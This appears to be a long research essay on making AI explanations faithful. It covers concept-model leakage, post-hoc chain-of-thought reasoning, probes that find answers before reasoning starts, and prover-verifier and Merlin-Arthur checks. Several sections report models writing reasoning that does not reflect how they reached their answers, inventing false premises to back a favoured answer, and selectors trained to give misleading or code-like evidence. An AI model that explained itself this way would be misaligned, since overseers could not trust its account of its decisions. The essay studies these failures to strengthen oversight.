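It could do this because the extractor reports probabilities, not yes-or-no values. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the extractor might give the 9 a probability of 0.002 and the 0 a probability of 0.0001. Both are close to zero, but the predictor can learn from the difference. In general, the probability depends on how far the image lies from the extractor's learned boundary between "4" and "not 4", so it preserves part of the arrangement of the images, including differences that have nothing to do with 4s.

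Mahinpei and colleagues checked this by computing the single direction along which the images varied most. An image's position along that direction had a correlation of −0.72 with the "is a 4" output and −0.67 with the "is a 5" output. That position alone predicted with 86% accuracy whether the digit was odd or even.

This makes it less reassuring that separate training doesn't reward an extractor for determining the answer. The extractor's numbers can still contain information about the answer, and a predictor trained on them can learn to use it.

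### Why rounding is not a complete cure

One remedy is to round every probability to yes or no before the predictor receives it. This removes all the leakage in the digit example, since 0.002 and 0.0001 both become "no". Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, repeated the experiment and got 67.3% accuracy with probabilities and 50.5% with rounded values. They conclude that rounding prevents leakage completely. Parisini and colleagues also hold that independently trained models with yes-or-no values have no leakage by construction.

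Mahinpei and colleagues disagree because of a further experiment they ran with deliberately meaningless concepts. They treated each image as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel, cut the space in two at random, and defined a concept as being on one side of the cut. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones, this time among 0s, 1s, 6s and 7s.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with yes-or-no values | Accuracy with probabilities |
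|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

One cut gives little information, but many cuts together narrow down where an image lies. A long list of yes-or-no values can therefore reveal a lot about the input even if none of the concepts means anything to a person.

Part of this dispute is about the word "leakage". The yes-or-no values in the table are the true values of the random concepts, so both formulas would give zero. The experiment does prove that a predictor's success with a list of concepts is no evidence that the concepts are relevant in the way their names suggest.

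The extractor's mistakes leave another gap in the "by construction" claim. Suppose 200 patients have no bone spurs, and half have mild arthritis and half severe. If the extractor wrongly reports a spur in 2 of the mild cases and 20 of the severe ones, then 20 of the 22 patients with a false report have severe arthritis. Although the reported value is only a "yes", it gives information about severity that the true value doesn't, so I(y;ĉ | c) is above zero. Rounding limits each concept to one bit, but it can't guarantee that the bit carries information only about the concept.

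Rounding also discards uncertainty that may be useful. Lockhart and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which an unclear concept was itself a clue to the answer, and rounding reduced accuracy on it from 99.7% to 51.9%. To address this, they run the extractor many times with random parts of the network switched off, round the result each time, and pass on the average. This raised accuracy on that dataset to 95.2%, while accuracy on the digits stayed at chance.

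### What later measurements found

The second formula is hard to compute exactly, so researchers estimate it by training two classifiers. One predicts the answer from the true concept values, and the other from the true and reported values together. If the second does better, the reported values contain information about the answer that the true values lack. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) tested this method on artificial data where they controlled how much information could leak. The estimates fell as they reduced that amount in nearly all of their setups. A few estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity. The researchers leave tests on real-world datasets to later work.

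Ragkousis and Parbhoo estimate the same quantity and also identify the cases it affects. They train a decision tree on the true yes-or-no values, which sorts the cases into groups, and then let the tree use the extractor's probabilities. If the tree can use the probabilities to split a group that it could not split with the true values, the predictions for that group depend on leaked information. The other groups are unaffected.

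Accuracy is a poor substitute for such measurements. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple 3D shapes, and both got every concept and every answer right. The models differed only in how much weight the concepts had in training. When the researchers replaced all the reported values with the true ones, the model trained with less weight on the concepts scored 67 percentage points below a predictor trained on true values, while the other lost no accuracy. The lower-scoring model's predictor evidently needed information that the true values lacked. Giving the concepts more weight generally reduced leakage but never eliminated it.

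Training rewards an extractor when each number is enough to predict its concept, but a number that encoded the entire picture would also meet this requirement. Almudévar and colleagues therefore add a penalty that makes each number predictable from the true value of its concept, so that it contains no other information.

To measure the effect, they left some known properties off the concept list. They then calculated how much of the uncertainty about those properties the model's internal numbers removed, beyond what the true concept values already removed. The table gives the results for their strictest penalty.

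| Images | Ordinary network | Concept model | Concept model with penalty | Accuracy without and with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, horizontal position unlisted | 35.0% | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9%, 24.9% |
| 3D shapes, floor and wall colors unlisted | 45.5% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100%, 30.1% |
| Small photographs in ten classes | 19.8% | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8%, 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6%, 73.5% |
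| Animals | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1%, 88.7% |

On the two artificial datasets, the concept models got most of their accuracy from unlisted properties, and lost it when the leak was closed. The concept models trained on real photographs contained about as much unlisted information as ordinary networks, and the penalty lowered their figures by no more than 1.4 percentage points. On the first dataset, the concept model also kept some information about vertical position, which was irrelevant to the answer. So leakage can occur without any pressure to improve accuracy, as it did with the digits.

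### The case for keeping some leakage

Those drops in accuracy are the starting point for Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, who argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. The main premise is that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. If "scales" is missing from a list, a model that uses only the list will struggle to identify reptiles, no matter how good its extractor is. A complete list would satisfy

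I(Y;X | C) ≈ 0

which means that the input X would reveal almost nothing more about the answer to someone who already knew the concept values. Concept labels are expensive, and experts can't anticipate every concept that a task will need, so few lists come close. The builder then has to accept poor accuracy or let other information through.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign under two conditions. The extractor's output must contain the information about the answer that the list of concepts lacks. The output must also be divisible into one part for each concept, which changes when a person corrects that concept, and a remainder that stays the same. To encourage this, training also penalizes errors in the answer when all the named concepts have their true values. The predictor then learns to use the named values for what they mean and the remainder for everything else.

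The main experiment used the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. The leaky model's predictor could also use 500 unnamed numbers, while the comparison model was an independently trained model that had only the 22 concepts. The leaky model identified 73.3% of the birds, and the comparison model identified 47.6%. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well. The leaky model also responded well to a person's corrections.

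Espinosa Zarlenga then compared how the two predictors used the concepts. Both compute a weighted sum for each species, so the five concepts with the largest weights can be listed for each. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five. Two copies of the non-leaky model with different random starting points shared only slightly more, 4.45, while a leaky model trained without the extra term shared only 2.01. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that if the non-leaky model counts as interpretable, it is hard to see why the well-trained leaky one shouldn't.

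The experiment refutes the claim that leakage always ruins a concept model. It is less convincing about interpretability, because the comparison of weights covers only the five largest for each species and omits the combined effect of the small ones. If the inputs were of similar size, five weights of 2 would add up to 10, while 500 weights of 0.05 would add up to 25. The accuracy figures suggest that the unnamed numbers mattered a great deal. For at least a quarter of the photographs, the leaky model was right and the other was wrong. The named concepts can hardly account for that, since both models predicted them about equally well, so reading the 22 values for one of those birds doesn't explain the leaky model's answer.

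Espinosa Zarlenga anticipates this objection and replies that no model with an incomplete list can fully explain its predictions, whether it leaks or not. That seems wrong for a model whose predictor receives only the listed values, without leakage, because the predictor's answer then follows entirely from the list, even when the answer is incorrect. An incomplete list doesn't explain why the bird is a goldfinch, but it can still explain why the predictor classified it as one. An overseer who has to answer for the model's decisions needs the second explanation at least as much as the first. A model with 500 unnamed inputs loses the guarantee that made coupled architectures attractive, because its predictor used more than the listed concepts.

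None of the measures covers the other fault either. A leaky model can predict "black wings" accurately and respond well to corrections while its extractor gets the wing color from the shape of the head. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leaked information may include misleading shortcuts and that this is a legitimate worry, but sets it aside as a general problem of neural networks, not one specific to concept models. For a hospital, it may be the main worry. If the unnamed numbers in a cancer model contained the brand of the scanner, the model could still do well on every proposed test.

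In practice, though, the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. As a next step, Almudévar and colleagues propose adding an unnamed component to hold the useful information missing from the list, so that each named value could carry information only about its concept. This is close to benign leakage. It would improve on ordinary leakage because people would at least know where the unexplained information was and could measure how much of an answer came from it.

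But adding an extra component does not by itself keep other information out of the named values. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this on a small artificial problem where the answer depended on three independent yes-or-no facts, only two of which were named concepts. Someone who knows only two of the facts can get 75% of the answers right. A jointly trained model with just those two concepts got more than 90%, so its concept values must have contained information about the third fact. Adding an extra component with no assigned concept did not solve this, because it did not consistently capture the third fact and sometimes contained information about the other two.

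Builders can also try to complete the list of concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that if leakage makes the reported probabilities predict the answer better than the true values do, experts should look for concepts that are missing or too broad. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, look for contradictions among the listed concepts. They imagine a traveler who believes the earth is flat and knows only the distances to the North and South Poles. The traveler expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks, but diving into the ocean shortens both, which makes no sense without the concept of depth. Their method searches a network's internal features for a missing concept that would resolve the contradiction, as depth does here. A person still has to work out what the concept is and name it.

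### When another model supplies the concepts

Having people choose the concepts and label the examples is slow and costly, so many newer systems use other models instead. In the label-free method of Oikarinen and colleagues, a language model lists concepts for each possible answer. A vision-language model then replaces human annotators by scoring how well each concept fits each picture, and the extractor learns to reproduce those scores.

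This adds two unexplained steps before the extractor, which is the step the relocation argument is about. Nobody can say exactly why the language model listed "a long tail" and left out something else, or why the vision-language model gave that phrase a high score for a given picture. The extractor imitates those scores, so even someone who understood it completely would not know why the vision-language model assigned them.

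Using a model to supply the reference labels also changes what an accuracy test measures. Koh and colleagues compared their extractor with radiologists' ratings, so a high score meant that it agreed with experts. With labels from a model, a high score means that the extractor agrees with that model, and any error they share counts as correct. For example, an extractor trained on labels from a vision-language model that associates "webbed feet" with water would learn to report webbed feet for birds photographed on lakes, and the test would count those reports as correct.

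The masking results of Raman and colleagues give some reason to doubt that concept values track the parts they name. Their label-free model identified 74.6% of the birds, compared with 67.1% for the standard concept model. But hiding the relevant part of the bird changed the model's concept values by 0.053 on average, and hiding an irrelevant part changed them by 0.052. The test covered only one dataset and one label-free method, and such small changes could also mean that the values are hard to move. Even so, there is no sign that the values depended more on the parts they name than on other parts.

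Automatically generated concept lists can also be incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that label-free models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, which implies that their lists leave out something useful. Generating the lists also requires a large model that knows the subject, and a specialized field may not have one.

A person can still check some of these concepts directly, most easily the concrete, visible ones. Anyone can look at a photograph and see whether the bird has webbed feet, whichever model supplied the training labels. But a language model may also propose concepts such as "looks aggressive", for which people have no agreed standard, so they have nothing independent to check the value against.

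## Written reasoning as the only route to the answer

A text generator can include things in an explanation that a selector or a concept extractor cannot, such as a fact missing from the input, the reason a clue matters, or the steps of a calculation. For the review about Iran, it could write that the country's name counted against the film. But it doesn't have to, and a paragraph of free text can hold far more undeclared information than ten ratings can.

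### Why chain-of-thought is not a bottleneck

Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022), in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, point out that the input can still affect the answer directly whenever the final step receives both the input and the explanation. A model that uses chain-of-thought can therefore answer directly from the question and ignore what it has just written.

Sometimes a model's answer plainly contradicts its written reasoning. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model correctly wrote that a hummingbird weighs much more than a pea, then gave an answer that contradicts this. In most cases nothing looks wrong, but that doesn't prove that the model used its reasoning. If it didn't, mistakes are also harder to repair, because a user can correct a faulty step and let the model answer again, and the answer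 may still be wrong.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, measured how much the answers of five small language models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families depend on their written reasoning. The models answered two-choice questions about whether a historical statement contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whether a social behavior is acceptable, and whether a sentence about sports is plausible. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with three dots on questions a model had answered correctly, at most 20% of the answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they instead inserted reasoning with a mistake that pointed to the wrong answer, more than half of the answers about anachronisms changed in every model. So the models often didn't need the written reasoning, but it could still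 change their answers.

To turn the text into a real bottleneck, builders have to keep the question away from whatever computes the answer.

### Passing only the explanation to a second model

Wiegreffe and colleagues built such a system from two copies of T5, a language model with 220 million parameters. They trained the first copy to write explanations like those of human annotators, without including the correct answers in its training. They trained the second to choose an answer from human explanations. Joining the two guarantees that the answer comes from the explanation, but it doesn't show how the first copy arrived at that explanation.

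The table compares this pipeline's accuracy with that of a single T5 model that gave only an answer and one that gave both an answer and an explanation.

| Task | Answer only | Answer and explanation from one model | Two-stage pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, three labels | 91.0% | 90.8% | 89.1% |
| Common-sense questions, three choices | 69.2% | 64.8% | 53.5% |
| Common-sense questions, five choices | 61.8% | 55.6% | 45.5% |

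The pipeline lost little accuracy on the sentence pairs, where annotators were told to write self-contained explanations. On the common-sense questions, it scored 10 to 11 percentage points lower than a model half its size that also generated explanations.

Part of the loss came from information that even the human explanations left out, as in the hamburger example. The rest came from how the first copy wrote its explanations. When Wiegreffe and colleagues gave the second copy explanations from the single model that also produced answers, the second copy's accuracy on the three-choice questions rose from 53.5% to 62.0%. The single model had trained on the correct answers, so its explanations pointed more clearly to one choice.

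Wiegreffe and colleagues argue that an explanation has to depend on what it explains, so the first copy must implicitly predict an answer before it can justify one. To write that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time, it must already rate "have fun" as likelier than "indigestion". This is close to the third premise of the relocation argument, that the explainer can settle the answer in advance, but here it almost has to. Builders who want such a pipeline to be more accurate therefore have a reason to make the explainer better at predicting the answer, which puts more of the decision in the part that nobody can read.

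People's ratings of an explanation are a poor guide to how much it helps the second model. Kunz and colleagues compared two generators that wrote explanations for common-sense questions, one trained only to explain and the other trained to label the answers as well. Three annotators judged that 28.5% of the first generator's explanations gave a valid line of reasoning, against 10.7% of the second's. But a classifier adapted to each generator's explanations was about equally accurate with both, scoring 46.0% with the first and 46.8% with the second. The classifier also received the question, so these figures don't show how well it could answer from the explanation alone.

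### A program that runs correctly and gives the wrong answer

Lyu and colleagues replaced the second model with ordinary software. In their method, Faithful CoT, a language model translates the question into a program with comments in plain English. A deterministic solver, such as the Python interpreter, then runs the program to produce the answer. The solver contains no neural network, so anyone who can read the code can recompute the answer by hand.

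One of their examples is about a man called Martin. If he eats Cheerios for breakfast every day, he will lose 1.25 pounds a week, and if he eats donuts, he will gain 1.75 pounds a week. The question is how much his weight will differ between the two options after five weeks. The language model wrote a program that does the following:

1. It sets the pounds lost per week to 1.25, the pounds gained per week to 1.75, and the number of weeks to 5.
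2. It multiplies each weekly figure by 5, which gives 6.25 pounds lost and 8.75 pounds gained.
3. It subtracts the first result from the second, which gives 2.5.

The right answer is 15, because Martin would weigh 15 pounds more after gaining 8.75 pounds than after losing 6.25. The interpreter made no mistake, but the translation is wrong because it stores the loss as a positive number and then subtracts it as if it were a gain.

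A reader can find this error quickly and fix it by changing a minus sign to a plus sign. That is an advantage over chain-of-thought, since the corrected program is certain to return 15. But the program doesn't show why the model dropped the sign. Perhaps the word "difference" led it to subtract, or perhaps it had trained on similar problems in which both quantities were gains. Either cause would produce the same program, but they would lead to different mistakes on other problems.

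The comments don't explain it either. The support given for the comment on the number of weeks is "there are 7 days in a week", which has nothing to do with why the number is 5. The interpreter ignores the comments, so the guarantee covers only the code, but people who can't program would read only the comments. Removing all comments from the examples given to the model barely changed its accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of school math problems (72.8% without comments, 72.3% with). But on puzzles about family relationships, accuracy fell from 58.9% to 9.3%, so the comments did help the model write the right code there.

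The value of the guarantee depends on how much of the work the solver does. On GSM8K it does a lot, and accuracy fell from 72.3% to 21.5% when Lyu and colleagues had the language model compute the answer from its own program instead. On another task, the model must judge whether sentences such as "Sam Darnold passed the puck" are plausible. The program for that sentence sets Darnold's sport to "football" and the sport of passing a puck to "hockey", and the interpreter only checks whether the two match. The model supplied all the knowledge about sports when it translated the sentence into a program. If it had written that Darnold plays hockey, the interpreter would have returned "plausible".

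The researchers acknowledge this limit. They guarantee that the problem-solving stage is faithful but describe the translation stage as "still opaque". Their study of 100 wrong answers on GSM8K is consistent with this. The model had asked itself a wrong sub-question in 49 cases, written code that failed to answer a correct sub-question in 24, and misread the problem, as it did with Martin, in 12.

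*Logic-LM* (2023), which divides the work the same way for logic puzzles, guarantees faithful reasoning only if the problem is formulated correctly. This is a slightly different sense of "faithful". Martin's program fully determined the answer of 2.5, so it is faithful by construction, but it is not faithful to the question about Martin.

A translation can also fail by leaving out what people take for granted. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) describes a problem about whether Harry gains knowledge from *Walden*. The solver answers "uncertain" because the translation leaves out the facts that Harry is a person and *Walden* is a book. *HyperLogic* (2026) used two models to translate each problem independently, along with several rounds of auditing and a review by human experts, but still warns that both models may have misread a problem in the same way.

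### Training a model to answer from its reasoning alone

Programs suit arithmetic and logic better than questions that depend on general knowledge. On one set of such yes-or-no questions, Faithful CoT scored 63.0% and ordinary chain-of-thought 72.5%. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) keeps the reasoning in ordinary language and trains a single model for both stages. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads a question and writes reasoning up to a fixed length, such as 100 tokens (words or parts of words) for GSM8K. The same model then predicts the answer from the reasoning alone, with the question removed.

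Training rewards the model by

R = ln π(answer | reasoning) − ln π′(answer | reasoning′)

Here π is the probability the model gives the correct answer after its own reasoning, and π′ is the probability an untrained copy gives that answer after the copy's own reasoning′. The reward is positive if the trained model's reasoning makes the correct answer more likely. A separate penalty discourages the model from writing too differently from the untrained copy.

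The change was largest on sums of fifteen numbers. Before training, the model listed the numbers and stated a wrong total. Afterward it added them one at a time ("6 + 89 = 95", then "95 + 38 = 133"), and its accuracy rose from 1% to 98%. Average accuracy across five tasks rose from 19.2% to 66.6%. A model that trained in the same way but kept access to the question averaged 70.2%. Removing the question lowered accuracy most on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, where the model without the question scored 55.5% and the model with it scored 68.7%.

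The method guarantees that the answer comes from the text, but Viteri and colleagues concede that the text may not record how the model reached the answer, since the model could compute it while reading the question and write a justification afterward. Training also rewards both stages together for a correct answer, and this kind of joint training led selectors and predictors to develop codes.

To test for a private code, they gave the trained Llama model's reasoning about GSM8K problems to other language models, including the much older and weaker GPT-2. As training progressed, the reasoning became more useful to those models too. This is good evidence against a code that only Llama can read, but it doesn't help much in determining whether the answer came before the reasoning, because GPT-2 could also have read an answer that Llama had worked out in advance and written down.

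The better argument is that a language model performs a fixed number of steps for each token it reads or writes, so if a problem needs more steps than the model can perform while reading the question, it has to do the rest while writing. This is convincing for the sum of fifteen numbers, which the untrained model almost never got right, but less so for the multiple-choice science questions in the tests, because a model may already know many of the answers.

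Their results hint at this. They damaged the reasoning and compared how much accuracy the bottleneck model lost with how much the model that could still use the question lost. On the science questions, cutting text from the beginning lowered the bottleneck model's accuracy by 44 percentage points more than the other model's, but cutting from the end lowered it by only 7 points more. If the bottleneck model built up to its answers step by step, the end should probably matter most, so it may have put the decisive information first. The figures are differences between two models, though, and other explanations are possible.

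### Reading the answer before the reasoning begins

Researchers can test more directly whether a model has an answer before it writes its reasoning. They record the model's internal numbers, called activations, just before the reasoning starts and train a probe to predict the final answer from them.

Cox and colleagues did this for their five models, with 500 questions for training and 500 for testing on each task. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. These are the results for the largest model, Gemma 2 9B:

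| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC of the probe before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Social behavior | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Sports sentences | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe scored highest where reasoning added nothing to accuracy and lowest where it added the most. In the other four models, the score for logical deduction was lower still, between 0.69 and 0.78. This fits the argument about computation. A model that can answer without writing anything has the answer before it starts to write, while a model that can't works out much of the answer in the text.

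*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov et al., 2026) studied two models built for long reasoning, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two collections of problems in which the model had to decide whether to use a software tool, for example to look something up. Probes predicted the decision before the first word of reasoning, with a score above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and collection and above 0.90 in the fourth. The score dropped early in the reasoning and returned almost to 1 by the end. The early prediction agreed with the final one more than 80% of the time. In the remaining sizable minority of cases, the model may have changed its decision while writing.

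A successful probe doesn't prove that the model has decided anything, because it may only be detecting whether a suitable tool is available, which usually predicts the decision too. Both teams therefore changed the activations directly, by adding the average difference between the two kinds of case. Esakkiraja and colleagues reversed up to 79% of decisions this way, but only 11% in one setting, even at full strength. Adding a difference taken from an unrelated task reversed none. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", and the only tool could change the volume. The unaltered model explained that it couldn't play music, while the altered model reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

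These interventions show that the information the probe detects can influence the decision, but both teams kept altering the activations while the model wrote, so the decision may not have been final before the reasoning began. Cox and colleagues also tried the method on a reasoning model, where it reversed few answers.

*Why2Speak* (2026) found that the decision comes much later in a model that chooses between acting and abstaining. Probes a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the reasoning scored between 0.64 and 0.68, hardly better than the 0.63 achievable from the input text alone. The score rose to 0.976 only at the end. The comparison with the input text makes this the more careful test, because it separates what the model has decided from what can be predicted from the question. Even the high final score calls for caution, because by then the activations may contain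 information copied from the reasoning.

*The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) also found signs that a network uses its written reasoning to reach the answer. A probe could recover the answer from every layer of a network that had its reasoning to draw on, but only from the middle and later layers of one trained without written reasoning. This suggests that the text had made the remaining problem easy.

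Whether the answer comes before the reasoning seems to depend on the model and the task, and most of this evidence comes from models with fewer than ten billion parameters. None of the probed models had a coupled architecture. But the explainer in a coupled model is usually the same kind of network, and it also processes the whole question before it generates any text, so the coupling can't prevent it from favoring an answer at that point.

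### Reasoning for an answer the model already favors

Reasoning written after a model has reached its answer can still be correct. If a model arrives at 133 before it writes "95 + 38 = 133", the sum is still right, and anyone can check it. The text can also change the answer, as the misleading arguments about anachronisms did. And in a true bottleneck, the predictor depends on the text whether or not the explainer had already reached an answer.

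A reader can no longer assume that the model would have answered differently if its reasoning hadn't supported the answer. This matters most when the early answer is wrong. Cox and colleagues used another language model to classify the reasoning in cases where their intervention had produced a wrong answer, and found two typical faults. In one, the model invented a false premise that supported the answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In the other, its premises were true but the answer didn't follow from them. The researchers had pushed the models toward these wrong answers, so the results don't show how often such faults occur in normal use.

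A text bottleneck, which gives the predictor only the written reasoning, makes it hard to produce an answer that the text doesn't support. Using a deterministic solver as the predictor makes it impossible. Neither catches an invented premise, however. If a program contains the false premise that Messi is a basketball player, the solver will still run it and derive an answer from that premise.

A model can reach a correct answer from false premises. Lyu and colleagues asked people to judge reasoning from Faithful CoT when the final answer was right. The judges considered 92% of the reasoning for math problems completely correct, but only 66.7% for yes-or-no questions about general knowledge. With only two possible answers, a model will often reach the right one through bad reasoning. One question was whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, and the model correctly answered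 "true" after writing that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India.

### Asking a model what else fits its explanation

Even a true explanation may leave out what determined the model's answer. Researchers often look for such gaps by planting an influence and checking whether the explanation mentions it. For example, they might ask a model whether 3! equals 3 or 6 and add a hint that the answer is 3. This method can only detect influences that someone has thought of in advance.

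Two of the researchers behind the STRIPE-X test have worked on a more general approach. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, ask whether an explanation is sufficient, meaning that it contains enough information to account for the model's output. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) gives a simple version of this idea as a probability:

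m(x) = Pr[f(z) = f(x)]

Here f(x) is the model's output for input x, and z is a random input to which the explanation of x also applies. The score is the share of such inputs that get the same output as x.

Suppose a model rejects a job application and explains that the applicant has only two years of experience. In fact, it rejects applicants with two years of experience only if they have no degree. If 95 of every 100 applicants with that much experience lack a degree, the explanation scores 0.95 for sufficiency. If only 50 do, it scores 0.5, although neither the model nor the explanation has changed. Nguyen and colleagues prove that any explanation that doesn't completely determine the output can be sufficient for one population of inputs and insufficient for another.

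The population is hard to specify for written explanations, because no dataset lists all the inputs that a given paragraph would fit. Nguyen and colleagues let the model supply them:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The model receives the explanation and writes other inputs that would fit it.
3. The model answers each of these new inputs.
4. The researchers compare the new answers with the original one.

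If the answers differ, the explanation is insufficient even for inputs the model produced. The researchers call the goal self-consistent sufficiency, and their measure of it SCSuff. In the example, the model might write applications from people with two years of experience, some of whom have a degree, and then accept the ones with a degree. The tester would learn that the explanation left something out without having suspected that degrees mattered.

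A coupled model can also fail this test, because its explainer may write something different, such as "led a team of twelve", about another applicant with two years of experience.

Nguyen and colleagues found that language models' explanations are generally insufficient. They call their test, SCSuff, a "favorable setting" because the model chooses the inputs on which it must be consistent. Larger and more accurate models scored only slightly differently from others, so better models don't seem to give more complete explanations. Where tests with planted influences were possible, their results agreed with those of SCSuff.

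A low score could mean that the explanation is missing information, though it doesn't identify what is missing, or that the model is bad at writing inputs that fit the explanation. A high score can be misleading if the model's inputs are too narrow. If it only writes applications from people without a degree, it will reject them all, and "two years of experience" will seem to fully explain the decisions. The researchers could also predict the highest and lowest scores from the model's activations, which might let anyone with access to the activations get a warning that an explanation is incomplete using less computation.

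## Checking an explanation without knowing how it was chosen

A mathematician who has checked every step of a proof can accept the theorem without knowing where the proof came from. If people could check a coupled model's explanations in the same way, they would not need to understand the explainer, and relocated opacity would do little harm.

Computer scientists formalize this idea as the interactive proof, in which a prover with unlimited computing power exchanges messages with a much weaker verifier. Under the definition in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026), some prover must be able to get the verifier to accept a true claim with high probability, and no prover may be able to get it to accept a false claim except with small probability.

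*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) applies this to a person reviewing a language model's argument, and calls the goal "verifiability without transparency". In its example, a model tells an organizer that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organizer picks one of the schedule's J requirements at random, such as that no speaker has two talks at once, and checks the schedule against the records for that requirement. If there is a conflict, this check finds it with a probability of at least 1/J, whatever the model writes in its defense. A check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing an error, so questions that merely ask for clarification don't count.

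That chance can be small. If a schedule has 100 requirements and one conflict, the organizer needs 299 independent random checks to find it with 95% probability, so checking all 100 in order would be quicker. People also make mistakes, so every extra check is another chance to wrongly reject a true claim. When the verifier is another language model, there may be no guarantee. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which describes such a system, warns that the prover may defend a wrong answer persuasively and the verifier may miss the error.

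### What a proof has that a quotation lacks

An explanation can be false, fail to support the answer, or leave out something that would change the answer. A proof only needs checking for the first two problems, because if its premises are true and its conclusion follows, no further fact can overturn it. Most evidence is weaker. For example, "I would happily see it again" supports a positive label, but not if the next words are "if someone paid me".

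Some everyday questions do resemble theorems. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021), Anil, Zhang and colleagues trained two networks, a prover and a verifier, to decide whether a picture contains a blue plus sign. Training rewarded the prover when the verifier answered "yes", right or wrong, and rewarded the verifier for answering correctly. The prover learned to send coordinates, and the verifier learned to check that part of the picture. If a blue plus is there, "yes" is correct whatever else the picture contains. If the picture has no blue plus, the prover can only point to the most convincing patch, which the verifier rejects. The verifier receives the picture as well as the message, so this is not a coupled architecture.

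A rationale trivially passes the check for truth, and readers can usually judge whether it supports the label, but they can't tell from the rationale alone what it leaves out. A concept extractor can fail even the check for truth. A program run by a solver can fail it too, although the program always supports its answer.

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) show in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* that an accurate quotation can mislead. They trained selectors to find evidence for any label they are given, even a wrong one. One review praised the appearance of a beer. As evidence for "positive", the model selected "two inches of frothy light brown head with excellent retention", and for "negative" it selected "really light body like water". The reviewer wrote both, but a reader who sees only the second phrase can't know that it comes from a passage about how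 the beer feels in the mouth.

Chang and colleagues also gave such selections to people and warned them that some were meant to mislead. For reviews of hotel cleanliness, readers still guessed the opposite of the reviewer's opinion 69% of the time, though often from passages that weren't about cleanliness.

### A selector that argues for the wrong answer

Chang and colleagues used misleading selections in training to stop selectors from developing codes. For the label "positive", a helpful selector picks words from positive reviews, and a hostile selector picks words from negative ones. A third network tries to identify which selector picked the words. A full stop doesn't work as a code because the hostile selector can find one just as easily, so the helpful selector does best with words that are much more common in positive reviews. The attacker that Liu and colleagues later added to joint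 training works on a similar principle.

The method matched human annotations better than two other methods did in five of six comparisons. The exception was the aroma of beer, where it scored 40 and the joint method of Lei and colleagues scored 57. But its proof assumes that the words in a review occur independently of each other, which is never true of real text.

Anil and colleagues proved that the order of play matters too. If the verifier chooses its strategy first, before either network receives a particular case, every stable outcome is a reliable protocol. If the prover chooses first, its best strategy is to send uninformative messages, because the verifier would adapt to anything else. Their result assumes that a perfectly reliable strategy exists, which is often false when explanations must be short.

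Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, need neither assumption. Their model has three parts, named after characters from the legend of King Arthur:

- Merlin, the helpful selector, passes on a part of the input that should lead to the right label.
- Morgana, the hostile selector, passes on a part of the same input that should lead to the wrong label.
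- Arthur, the classifier, receives one of these selections with no indication of its source, and returns a label or "don't know".

Suppose the task is to tell pictures of boats from pictures of islands, and sea and sky are equally common in both. Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur could develop a code in which a patch of sea means "boat" and a patch of sky means "island". Arthur would then classify every picture correctly, even though sea and sky are not themselves evidence for either class.

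If Morgana takes part in the training, it can pass on the sky from a picture of a boat, and Arthur will answer "island". Arthur can't distinguish this patch of sky from one Merlin selected, so it does better by answering "don't know" for both sea and sky. Merlin then has to pass on something that Morgana can't find in the other kind of picture, such as the boat.

This works even if Merlin settles the answer before it chooses the explanation, as an explainer might according to the relocation argument. In the published training procedure, both selectors receive the correct label along with the picture.

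Morgana also provides a partial check for omissions. In the three-bit example, the label equals a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, so a selector could pass on only the relevant bit and hide c. But Morgana could then pass on the other bit, which has the wrong value for half of all inputs, and often fool Arthur. If Merlin passes on c as well, Arthur can return "don't know" whenever c is missing or the accompanying bit is irrelevant. The explanation then has to include c, the control-flow feature.

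### How much information the selection must contain

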